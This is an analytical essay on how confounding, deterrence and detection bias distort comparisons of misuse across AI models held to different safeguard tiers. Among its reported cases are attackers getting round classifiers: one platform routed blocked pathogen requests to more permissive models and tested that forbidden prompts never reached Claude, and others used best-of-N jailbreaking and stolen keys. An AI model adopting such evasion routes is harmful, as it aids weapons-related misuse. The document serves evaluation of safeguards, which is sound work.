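# Confounding when comparing harm outcomes across AI models held to different safeguard tiers

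## How AI models are assigned to safeguard tiers, and what a fair comparison would require

A safeguard tier is a named level of protection (filters, monitoring, access limits, security against theft) that a developer requires for models it judges to have reached a given level of dangerous capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, both use such tiers and have moved their strongest models into higher ones since 2025.

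Developers choose a model's safeguard tier based on how dangerous the model is, so comparing the harm people do with models in each tier can mislead us about whether the higher tiers work. A heavily protected model might be misused more than a lightly protected one even if its safeguards stop almost all attempts, because it is more useful to attackers and draws more of them. It might also be misused less for reasons unrelated to its safeguards, such as a high price. Statisticians call this distortion confounding, and its severity depends on how models are assigned to tiers.

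### What a tier contains

Anthropic sets out its scheme in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework that dates from September 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026. The tiers go by the name AI Safety Level, or ASL. The baseline, ASL-2, consists of a usage policy, training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, checks on the data with which customers fine-tune a model, and channels for reporting dangerous outputs. ASL-3 builds on that. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, it includes:

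- classifiers, which are AI systems that watch a model's inputs and outputs in real time and block material that would help someone build a weapon;
- manual vetting of customers who want an exemption from the classifiers;
- a bounty of up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly any question in a domain;
- outside vendors who search the dark web for jailbreaks and leaked credentials;
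- procedures for patching what these searches turn up;
- tighter security around the model's weights, the files that a thief would need in order to run the model independently.

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic did not build them to stop romance scams, so a difference in scams between an ASL-3 model and an ASL-2 model is not evidence of whether the classifiers work.

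The safeguards under the ASL-3 label have also changed. In 2025 they included offline monitoring, in which slower, stronger classifiers review conversations afterwards. By February 2026 Anthropic had de-emphasised this because it had not found it actionable enough. It had also changed the real-time classifiers repeatedly, partly to cut their cost. Some people use ASL-3 models with no classifiers at all. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, people with US security clearances can use a government version on isolated networks, and a few hundred other users also have exemptions. Giving vetted users a version of a model with fewer safeguards is called trusted access.

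Anthropic separates capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, from safeguard tiers, which describe the protections around it. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of *new* weapons of this kind. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, lists that model as having likely crossed CB-1. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve on ASL-3 protections for CB-1, and to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses for CB-2. It no longer writes fixed lists of controls for future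 capability levels because it found them too rigid, so whatever comes after ASL-3 may be harder to define as a single treatment.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model counts as Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown software flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human involvement. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, regardless of its release plans.

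### How a model gets its tier

The first assignment to ASL-3 involved capability tests, a judgement under uncertainty, and safeguards chosen to match, but the judgement began before the tests. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2, Anthropic saw progress on its proxy tasks for biological weapons and decided to give its next top model stronger protections even if nobody had yet shown that the model needed them.

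The most telling test was a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A control group could use the internet but not Claude. Other participants had either Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25%, the Opus 4 group scored 63% ± 13 points (2.53 times the control score), and the Sonnet 4 group scored 42% ± 11 points (1.70 times). Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 was 2.8 times the control score.

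Opus 4 missed the threshold on this test, and Anthropic adds that every participant's plan contained critical failures. If taken at face value, and ignoring any error in the control score, the margins of error put Opus 4's ratio between 2.0 and 3.0, a range that includes 2.8, while Sonnet 4's range of about 1.2 to 2.1 does not. Anthropic also considered reports from some outside testers that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. It concluded that it could rule out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. It applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution and kept the option of reversing that decision.

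Anthropic put Opus 4 in the higher tier because of the danger it *expected*, and that expectation involved a good deal of guesswork. Anthropic says it is unsure because it does not know how skilled real attackers are, experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge it takes to build a weapon, and the tests use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

Anthropic has assigned most later models to a tier by using automated tests to compare their general capabilities with those of Opus 4. It requires ASL-3 for any model that matches or exceeds Opus 4, and reserves expensive human trials for models behind its frontier, whose tier is less clear. In February 2026 this rule put Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3, and left Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 and several older models under ASL-2. On one virology task with a threshold of 0.8, the most capable ASL-3 model scored 0.91 and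 the most capable ASL-2 model scored 0.64.

Because of this shortcut, the ASL-3 group contains Anthropic's newer and more capable models, while the ASL-2 group contains a small, fast model and many old ones. This confounds comparisons between the tiers, because general capability determines a model's tier and is also what attackers want, whether they are making a pathogen or a phishing kit.

OpenAI has done much the same. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it cited preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. On 1 September, after further evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety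 rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its safety framework at the time, and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a second model at the Critical level, GPT-6.1 Terra, with the protections it had built for Astra. Help Net Security reports that Terra costs a tenth as much per token as Astra, and OpenAI suggests it for bulk work such as reading invoices. The two models will probably have very different users, even though they share a tier and protections.

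Anthropic's latest change concerns another danger, AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for that danger, but conceded that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article that relays reporting by Gizmodo, describes two later filings with the US securities regulator. On 2 November Anthropic warned that it might be approaching a revised version of the threshold, and on 10 November it indicated that this threshold should count as reached. Anthropic can make that judgement on a forecast alone, because its policy counts an expected doubling in the pace of progress as well as an observed one.

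Developers also fit the safeguards to the model after the tier is settled. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic uses strong biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5 because the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Fable 5 is one configuration of a model that Anthropic also offers as Claude Mythos 5. Its requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design go to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model that answers in place of a refusal, which is known as fallback. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the same principle more generally, saying that the company asks at each stage whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI holds a model back when it needs more time to meet its standards, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that is never released to the public cannot appear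 in counts of public misuse, so the data lack some of the cases that worried developers most.

### The safeguard effect

For one model over one period, let Y(1) be the harm that occurs under the higher safeguard tier and Y(0) the harm that occurs under the lower tier. The safeguard effect is Y(1) − Y(0), so a negative number means the higher tier prevents harm. Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes because either could happen but only one does. For example, Opus 4 was released under ASL-3, so we can't observe the harm that would have occurred in its first year under ASL-2.

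A comparison across tiers fills the gap with harm from some other model. Write T = 1 for models in the higher tier, T = 0 for models in the lower one, and E for an average over models. Adding and subtracting E[Y(0) | T=1] gives:

```
E[Y | T=1] − E[Y | T=0]
    =   E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T=1]
      + ( E[Y(0) | T=1] − E[Y(0) | T=0] )
```

Anyone with complete records can calculate the top line. The middle line is the average safeguard effect among the higher-tier models, which is what we want to know. The bottom line is the error, which is how much more harm the higher-tier models would have caused than the lower-tier ones if all of them had only the lower tier's safeguards.

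A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Model A is held to the higher tier and leads to 20 incidents a year, but it would lead to 100 under the lower tier. Model B is held to the lower tier and leads to 15. Model A therefore looks worse by 5 incidents, even though its safeguards prevented 80. The error term is the apparent effect of +5 minus the true effect of −80, which is +85.

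Anthropic's own risk assessment implies a positive error term. Anthropic argues that its ASL-2 models add little catastrophic risk even if attackers have full access to them. It argues that publicly known jailbreaks of its ASL-3 models would pose a very significant threat without the added safeguards, and it rates the remaining risk with those safeguards as very low. If all of this is right, harm is close to zero in both tiers, and a plain comparison finds no effect of the safeguards even though their effect is large. The same thing happens in a house with a good thermostat. The boiler burns more fuel on cold days and the rooms stay at 20 degrees, so fuel appears to have no influence on warmth.

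The safeguard effect is the change in harm when the model stays fixed and only its tier changes. It is easily confused with the effect of having the model at all, which requires a different baseline. Anthropic has used two reasonable baselines for that second effect. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it counts harm relative to a world where attackers have only the tools of 2023. In its 2026 risk report, it also considers the risk its models add beyond that of other developers' systems.

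Even this definition relies on two assumptions that may not hold for safeguard tiers. The first is that "the higher tier" means a single thing. ASL-3 in May 2025 was not quite the same as ASL-3 in February 2026, so a careful study has to specify the version. The second is that harm from one model does not depend on another model's tier. Attackers can switch models, which is known as displacement. If someone gives up on a protected model and succeeds with an unprotected one, total harm has not changed, but a comparison of the two models counts this person twice, once as a success for the higher tier and once as a failure of the lower one.

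### Confounders, mediators and exposure

A confounder is a factor that influences both which safeguards a model gets and how much harm follows. The main one here is underlying hazard, the harm a model could help cause without safeguards. Developers test for this hazard and use the results to choose the tier, and a more hazardous model would lead to more harm if developers did nothing.

Epidemiologists call this pattern confounding by indication. The highest-risk cases get the strongest treatment, which makes the treatment look useless or harmful. For example, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards because doctors send the sickest people there. The problem is harder to correct for AI models. Hospitals have thousands of patients, including many borderline ones whom different doctors would place differently, while an AI developer has perhaps a dozen models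 in use and one rule for sorting them.

A mediator is a variable that the tier changes and that in turn changes the harm. For example, if classifiers make attackers give up, the drop in attempts is a mediator. Analysts should adjust for confounders because that removes error, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

Attacker interest (how many people try to misuse a model, and how skilled and persistent they are) is hard to account for because it is both a confounder and partly a result of the safeguards. A model's capability attracts attackers, which confounds the comparison, but its classifiers also drive some of them away, which is part of the safeguards' effect. A count of attempts after launch mixes the two. Measuring interest before the safeguards were applied would avoid the problem, but Opus 4 had ASL-3 safeguards from its first day in public,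 so no such period exists for it.

Exposure, the amount of use during which harm could occur, raises a similar difficulty. It can be measured in accounts, conversations or days of availability. Dividing incidents by exposure helps when usage differs for reasons unrelated to safeguards, such as price. But if fewer people use a model because its tier restricts access to vetted customers, lower exposure is one of the ways the tier works, and a rate per conversation leaves out that benefit. Published comparisons should give both the total number of incidents and the rate.

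A fair comparison needs two groups of use that would have produced the same harm under the same tier. The groups should have equal underlying hazard, cover the same period, face equally motivated attackers at the outset, and have access rules that differ only where the tier itself changes them. They also need equal effort to find misuse, because a difference in detection can otherwise look like a difference in harm (detection bias). Randomly assigning safeguards would meet most of these conditions by design, whereas researchers using any other method have to argue that the conditions hold.

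### Which harm to count

So far Y has stood for "harm", but it could measure at least four different outcomes, and an effective tier should not change them all in the same direction.

| Outcome | What it counts | What an effective higher tier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Efforts to misuse the model, whatever comes of them | Lower the number if attackers give up or go elsewhere; otherwise leave it alone |
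| Blocked attempts | Efforts that the safeguards stop | Usually raise the number, unless attackers stop trying |
| Successful misuse | Efforts that get the attacker useful help | Lower the number |
| Harm in the world | Victims, losses, damage | Lower the number, provided the help mattered and the attacker finds no substitute |

The number of blocked attempts is the easiest measure to misread, because a rise can result from better classifiers or more attackers, and the developer's log of blocks looks the same in both cases. The counts also may not be comparable across tiers, because if a model has no real-time classifiers, the developer can record only the model's refusals.

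Successful misuse is a more relevant outcome, but it comes in degrees. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may receive a vaguer or less accurate answer than the unprotected model would have given. Published cases are also often hard to classify as successes or failures. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyber operations to biological misuse. Some of these attackers may have got useful help before Anthropic stopped them. Anthropic also selected the cases for being notable and novel, so they are not a representative sample of misuse.

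Real-world harm is the outcome everyone cares about, but it is nearly useless as a measure for the dangers that ASL-3 targets because they are so rare. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that there are no solid real-world statistics for quantifying the risk of AI-assisted weapons. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of contributing to a catastrophic attack, and the higher tier halves that chance. The safeguard would be very valuable, yet there would almost certainly be no attacks under either tier this year or for many years after. Nearly all the available evidence therefore concerns attempts, blocks and disrupted cases.

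## Raw comparisons of recorded misuse across tiers

The simplest way to compare two tiers is to count the recorded misuse of the models in each and see which count is higher. Suppose, generously, that the record is perfect and contains every successful misuse and nothing else. The comparison can still give the wrong answer, because the number of successes depends on more than the safeguards:

```
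harm = attempts × success rate without safeguards × share let through
```

The success rate without safeguards is the chance that an attempt would get the attacker useful help from the bare model, and it rises with the model's underlying hazard. The share let through is the fraction of those otherwise successful attempts that still succeed with the safeguards in place. Only this share measures how well the safeguards block misuse.

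### How a working safeguard can look harmful

Take two invented models over one year. The bottom row is the counterfactual, which nobody gets to observe.

| | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Let through | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-tier model | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Higher-tier model | 4,000 | 40% | 5% | 80 |
| Higher-tier model with the lower tier's safeguards | 4,000 | 40% | 50% | 800 |

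The higher tier's safeguards cut its harms from 800 to 80, a true ratio of 0.1. On the raw count, the tier looks 1.6 times worse than the lower tier, which had 50 harms. The raw difference is +30 harms and the safeguard effect is −720, so the raw comparison is off by 750 harms.

Because the factors multiply, the error is easy to trace in ratios:

```
raw ratio = ratio of attempts × ratio of success rates × ratio of shares let through
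   1.6    =         4         ×           4            ×             0.1
```

The higher-tier model receives four times as many misuse attempts, and each is four times as likely to succeed without safeguards. This inflates the raw ratio by a factor of 16, more than enough to hide a tenfold reduction in harm. To match the lower-tier model's 50 harms, the higher-tier safeguards could let through at most 3.1% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. An analyst relying on the raw count would call safeguards that let through 5% a failure and safeguards that let through 3% a success, although both are far better than the 50% they replaced.

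Dividing by attempts removes only part of the confounding. The higher-tier model leads to 80 harms in 4,000 attempts (2%) and the lower-tier model to 50 in 1,000 (5%), so the ratio of the rates is 0.4. This correctly shows less harm per attempt under the higher tier, but the ratio is still four times too high because an attempt on the more capable model is more likely to cause harm if nothing blocks it. Dividing by the number of attempts that would have succeeded without safeguards would recover the true ratio of 0.1, but a developer's logs don't contain that number, since the entry for a blocked request doesn't show whether the answer would have helped the attacker.

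The counterfactual row also rests on the assumption that the lower tier's safeguards would let through half of the would-be successes on either model. They might let through a larger share on a model that attackers study more closely. If they let through 60%, the counterfactual would be 960 harms.

### Restricted access and the opposite bias

Raw comparisons can also make strong safeguards look more effective than they are, if something other than the safeguards reduces the number of attempts. Suppose the higher-tier model gets only 100 attempts because its developer restricts access to a small group of customers for a reason unrelated to the tier, such as a shortage of computing power. The model then leads to 100 × 40% × 5% = 2 harms, and the raw ratio is 2/50, or 0.04. With the lower tier's safeguards and the same customers, it would have led to 20 harms, so the true ratio is still 0.1.

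The direction of the bias depends on whether attempts fall by a larger factor than hazard rises. At 250 attempts, a quarter of the lower-tier model's number, the drop in attempts would exactly offset the fourfold difference in hazard, and the raw ratio would happen to be right.

The true effect also depends on what counts as part of the tier. If the access restriction is one of the tier's rules, moving the model to the lower tier would also open it to the public. Suppose this brought back the 4,000 attempts and half of the would-be successes got through, causing 800 harms. The true ratio would then be 2/800, or 0.0025, and the same raw figure of 0.04 would *understate* the effect by a factor of 16. Both versions produce the same data, so an analyst has to decide whether access limits are part of the treatment before interpreting the raw figure.

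### Deterrence

So far we have assumed that the number of attempts stays the same when the safeguards change, but attackers respond to safeguards. Suppose the higher-tier model, which drew 4,000 attempts, would have drawn 6,000 under the lower tier's weaker safeguards. It would then have led to 6,000 × 40% × 50% = 1,200 harms. The stronger safeguards therefore prevent 1,120 harms instead of 720, and the true ratio is 0.067 instead of 0.1.

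Attempts are now a mediator, and an analyst who holds them fixed at 4,000 still gets 720, which understates the total effect.

The number of the 1,120 prevented harms attributed to deterrence depends on the order of the subtraction. If the 2,000 attempts disappear first, while the weak safeguards are still in place, deterrence prevents 400 harms and blocking prevents the other 720. If the strong safeguards come first, blocking prevents 1,080 harms and deterrence prevents only 40, because the strong safeguards would have stopped most of those 2,000 attempts anyway. Both splits are correct, so a developer who claims a particular number for deterrence should say what it assumes about blocking.

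Deterred attackers may also switch to another model. Suppose 500 of the lower-tier model's 1,000 attempts, and 25 of its 50 harms, came from people who had given up on the higher-tier model. If the higher-tier model had weaker safeguards, those 25 harms would not have happened on the lower-tier model, so the net number of harms prevented across both models is 1,095.

### The causal graph

Epidemiologists draw this kind of reasoning as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second. Here, underlying hazard has arrows to the tier, to attempts and to the success rate without safeguards. The tier has arrows to the share let through and, because of deterrence, to attempts. Price and general access rules also have arrows to attempts. Attempts, the success rate without safeguards and the share let through all have arrows to harm.

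The safeguard effect follows the arrows that leave the tier. Confounding follows paths that run backwards from the tier to hazard, then forward to harm through either attempts or the success rate. Statisticians call these back-door paths. Comparing models of equal hazard closes both paths and keeps deterrence in the estimate, as an analyst should want. But developers sort models into tiers by hazard, so there may be few models of equal hazard in different tiers.

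Comparing models at equal numbers of misuse attempts is a poor substitute. A model's hazard can still affect harm through the success rate of those attempts, and the comparison leaves out any harm that safeguards prevent by deterring attempts. It also creates a new bias, because people who keep trying against strict safeguards are probably more skilled and determined than people who try against weak ones.

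Differences in attackers' skill can distort harm estimates even within a single model. Suppose experts make half of the higher-tier model's 4,000 attempts and amateurs make the other half. Without safeguards, 70% of the experts' attempts and 10% of the amateurs' would succeed. The safeguards miss 9% of the experts' would-be successes and 1% of the amateurs'. These rates average 40% and 5%, as in the example above, and multiplying the averages by the number of attempts gives 80 harms. The actual total is 128, with 126 from the experts and 2 from the amateurs. A developer that tests its safeguards against a typical attacker will therefore underestimate the harm if the attackers who get the most out of the model are also the best at getting past its filters.

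### Anthropic's threat report of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September threat report introduced above, is the closest thing to a public comparison of this kind. It covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic calls it illicit when a lab does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale.

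Anthropic reports no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. Across all seven areas, only one case involved them, and that was illicit distillation. The other cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

The figures compare Fable, which has the strongest safeguards Anthropic has ever applied to a model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), with a mixed group of less protected models. This isn't a clean comparison of two tiers, because that group includes both ASL-2 and ASL-3 models, and Anthropic rarely says which version of Claude an attacker in its cyber cases used.

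Anthropic attributes the absence of cyber cases for Fable to safeguards that "greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks". There is a reasonable argument for this. Anthropic describes the cyber skills of Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable, as uniquely attractive to malicious actors. If Fable drew at least as many misuse attempts as Opus, and the model without safeguards is more dangerous, then the lack of successful misuse means Fable's safeguards let very little through.

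But Anthropic had already made almost the same claim about Fable on 12 June, three days after its release, when there was hardly any record of misuse, so it must have been based on design and testing. The threat report is consistent with that claim, but also with several other explanations, most of which concern the number of misuse attempts.

The public could use Fable 5 for only about 65 of the roughly 274 days that the threat report covers. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, suspended it three days later to comply with US export controls, and brought it back on 1 July. Many of the cases date from before its release. Anthropic banned or first caught the users in four of its five biological cases in May, and the fraudulent dating apps were active in April. Fable wasn't available to these attackers, so they did not choose Opus or Sonnet over it.

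**Price and users.** Fable costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept this price for Fable's successor, Fable 5.1. After 7 July, Anthropic offered Fable to ordinary subscribers through usage credits instead of as part of their plan. These costs would matter to someone who wants to generate thousands of fake news stories. They probably matter less to people with stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model at the owner's expense. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political groups entirely on stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen key for about three weeks. Still, a stolen key presumably gives access only to the models available to the victim's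 account.

Anthropic also set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and acknowledged that this would frustrate users. Security researchers therefore have a reason to use Opus instead, as do attackers who pose as them. Because the safeguards cause this reduction in Fable's use, it is part of their total effect, unlike a reduction caused by price.

Anthropic picked the cases for being notable and novel, so nobody can use them to calculate a misuse rate for any model. The selection may slightly favour Anthropic's reading, since a serious attack run on Fable would have been about as notable as a case could be. Anthropic's statement that it found no such cyber activity on Fable or Mythos also seems to go further than the published cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) refers to earlier White House claims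 that Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, had distilled Fable, but in Anthropic's account of Moonshot, the vast majority of the requests went to Opus. If the White House was right, a single Fable case may be an undercount.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that Fable hands some flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and that Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days. The handoffs affect which model is named in a recorded misuse case, and the retention affects the chance of finding a case, so raw case counts are not comparable across models.

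Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable, but at its release only a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. As in the restricted-access example, a lack of misuse is therefore expected and is almost no evidence about filters. Anthropic has also seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview, and notes that the general public can't use either model.

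The distillation cases also contain the opposite bias. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, whose campaign targeted the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Labs prefer to copy capable models, so a count of distillation by model would put Opus far ahead of Haiku. Since Opus 4.6 is under ASL-3 and Haiku 4.5 is under ASL-2, someone could read such a count as evidence that ASL-3 increases misuse, although its extra protections are not aimed at distillation.

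### How surprising is an empty record?

Suppose Fable's safeguards made no difference and two cyber cases were expected during its 65 days. If cases arise independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none when m are expected is e^−m. For m = 2 that is 13.5%, so a model with ineffective safeguards would still have an empty record about one time in seven. The expected count would have to be three for the chance to fall to 5%.

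An expected count of two cases may well be too high, since it corresponds to 8.4 cases from one model over the full 274 days. Anthropic's chapter on cyber operations describes only six named groups across all the other models combined. If Fable alone had produced published cases at the same daily rate as all those models together, the expected number would be 1.4 and the chance of seeing none would be 24%. But Anthropic says that it published only some of its cyber cases. If it found many more and none involved Fable, the absence is more striking than this calculation suggests. Anthropic has not published the total number of cases, which would settle the question.

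The evidence is weaker still because investigators need time to notice an operation and shut it down. If this takes a month, only misuse that began in about the first 35 of Fable's 65 days could have appeared in the report. An expected count of two then falls to 1.1, and the chance of no recorded cases rises to 34%. Cases also tend to cluster, because criminals share tools and stolen keys. If cases always came in pairs, two expected cases would mean one expected pair, and the chance of no recorded cases would be 37%.

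The empty record is still some evidence that the safeguards work. If two cases would be expected without safeguards, the chance of seeing none is 13.5% with safeguards that do nothing and 82% with safeguards that stop 90% of cases. The empty record is then about six times as likely if the safeguards work, which should move an undecided reader a fair way towards Anthropic's view. If only half a case would be expected, the chances are 61% and 95%, and the record adds little support. Its weight therefore depends almost entirely on how many attackers would have used a weakly protected Fable during those weeks, which the threat report does not estimate.

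### What attackers did when they met the safeguards

The individual cases are better evidence than the count, because in some of them Anthropic could see attackers reacting to the safeguards. The clearest case is that of Zhipu, a Chinese lab also known as Z.ai. It appears to be the only distillation case involving Fable. Zhipu wanted to copy the cyber skills of leading American models and began with Fable, but gave up on it after Anthropic's safeguards degraded its attacks. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's top model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

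This is direct evidence of deterrence, so it doesn't have to be inferred from a difference in totals. But the misuse was also displaced, since Zhipu got its solutions from the other lab's model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Fable's safeguards protected Fable, but how much they slowed Zhipu down depends on how good the other model was. A raw count would record one failed attempt on Fable and a successful campaign elsewhere, which overstates the overall benefit of Fable's safeguards.

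In another case, the attacker moved to weaker models. Over several weeks and thousands of messages, a researcher outside the United States sought help with work on highly pathogenic bird flu, including plans to introduce mutations associated with spread between mammals. Anthropic's biological classifiers block this kind of request on its stronger models, so all of the exchanges were with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a more capable model would have given.

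The case counts against the lower tier, even though the attacker moved there because the higher tier's safeguards worked. In the invented example, if both models had the lower tier's safeguards, an attempt would lead to harm 20% of the time on the higher-tier model and 5% of the time on the lower-tier model. Pushing an attacker to the lower-tier model would therefore remove three quarters of the expected harm, but the raw comparison would show only an extra case on that model.

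Some attackers move to other companies' models, where Anthropic can't see their requests. One platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, including virologists seeking a grant to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. After Claude's classifiers blocked such requests, the platform's developer built a system that sent them to more permissive models from other companies, and wrote an automated test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. The better this system works, the fewer attempts Anthropic records, whether or not the research slows down.

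A model can also attract intense interest from attackers and have no recorded misuse. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 broke into an AI vendor's testing system, stole its keys, and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but failed after trying more than a dozen routes, so that model has no recorded misuse. Meanwhile, the attacker used the stolen keys for further intrusions, which are counted as misuse of models already on sale.

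## Differences in how misuse is detected, attributed and counted

The comparisons above assumed a perfect record of misuse. Real records are incomplete, and how incomplete they are depends on the model's tier, because a developer that thinks a model is dangerous also monitors it more closely.

```
recorded cases = true cases × share detected
```

Suppose people successfully misuse two models 100 times each in a year. The developer finds 60% of the cases on the higher-tier model and 20% on the lower-tier model. It records 60 and 20 cases, so the higher-tier model looks three times worse although the true numbers are equal. This is detection bias, and it multiplies the effect of the confounding described earlier. In the previous section's invented example, the higher-tier and lower-tier models led to 80 and 50 harms, a ratio of 1.6. With these detection rates, the developer would record 48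 and 10, a ratio of 4.8.

### How a higher tier changes the record

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators get leads from detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. They review the activity and, where the evidence allows, identify who is behind it. A higher tier adds classifiers, which produce more leads. It often also keeps data longer, which gives investigators more to read.

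An example is Anthropic's 30-day retention of Fable traffic, which began on 9 June 2026. Before then, some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing, and they can still use its other models on those terms. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one works.

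The rule changed nothing for ordinary subscribers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations on every model. The gap in detection between Fable and Opus should therefore be widest among businesses with zero-retention agreements, and attackers know about those agreements. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that the reseller platform behind the chikungunya grant application used a zero-retention channel to hide its content.

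Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes a reversal less than three months after the launch, following complaints from large customers. Detection rates may therefore differ between a July comparison of Fable with Opus and an October one, even if attackers behave the same way in both months.

For successful misuse, the bias can run in the opposite direction. A classifier both blocks requests and flags them for investigators, so an attacker who gets past it may also avoid being flagged. The developer then records nearly all the failed attempts on its best-protected model but misses many of the successful ones.

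Detection is also one of the ways a tier reduces harm. If a developer finds an attacker after a week and bans the account, the ban protects the people that attacker would have harmed later. But it also adds a case to the record, while an attacker who works undetected on another model for six months adds none. An analyst who corrects for detection has to remove its effect on the number of recorded cases without removing its effect on harm.

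### The precedent of hospital blood clots

Epidemiologists call this problem surveillance bias. In *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer*, Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero (2023) define it as a difference in how often a condition appears that is due to how doctors detect it rather than to the actual risk. They call some cancers "scrutiny-dependent" because the number recorded depends on how hard doctors look.

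The best-known hospital example concerns blood clots after surgery, which American regulators used as a measure of hospital quality. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung, Ju and colleagues, 2013) examined Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical patients discharged from 2,786 hospitals after one of 11 major operations. The study sorted the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned patients for clots. The group that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and reported 5.0 clots per 1,000. The group that scanned most did 167 scans and reported 13.5 clots, after adjustment for the patients' risk.

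Hospitals that scanned five times as often thus recorded 2.7 times as many clots. Hospitals with more accreditations and other marks of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more consistently than those with the fewest (95.5% against 93.3% adherence), yet they reported more clots (6.4 against 4.8 per 1,000). Patients who chose a hospital by its reported clot rate would have tended to avoid the better ones.

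The study is observational, so surveillance may not explain the whole gap. Doctors scan patients they suspect of having a clot, so a hospital with sicker patients will both scan more and find more. Risk adjustment corrects for this only to the extent that it shows up in insurance claims. But the same pattern appears where researchers compare screening routines directly. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of earlier studies, found clots in 5.5% of patients with severe head injuries where doctors scanned only on suspicion, and in 20.7% where they scanned everyone twice a week. The higher figure comes from a single group of patients.

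Surveillance bias seems to be weaker for severe outcomes. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19* pooled 16 studies that reported how many patients had a CT scan for clots in the lungs. The share of patients scanned explained 69% of the variation between studies in clots of any size. It explained only 14% of the variation in clots outside the smallest branches of the arteries, and that association was not statistically significant. An analysis of 16 studies could easily miss a moderate effect, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

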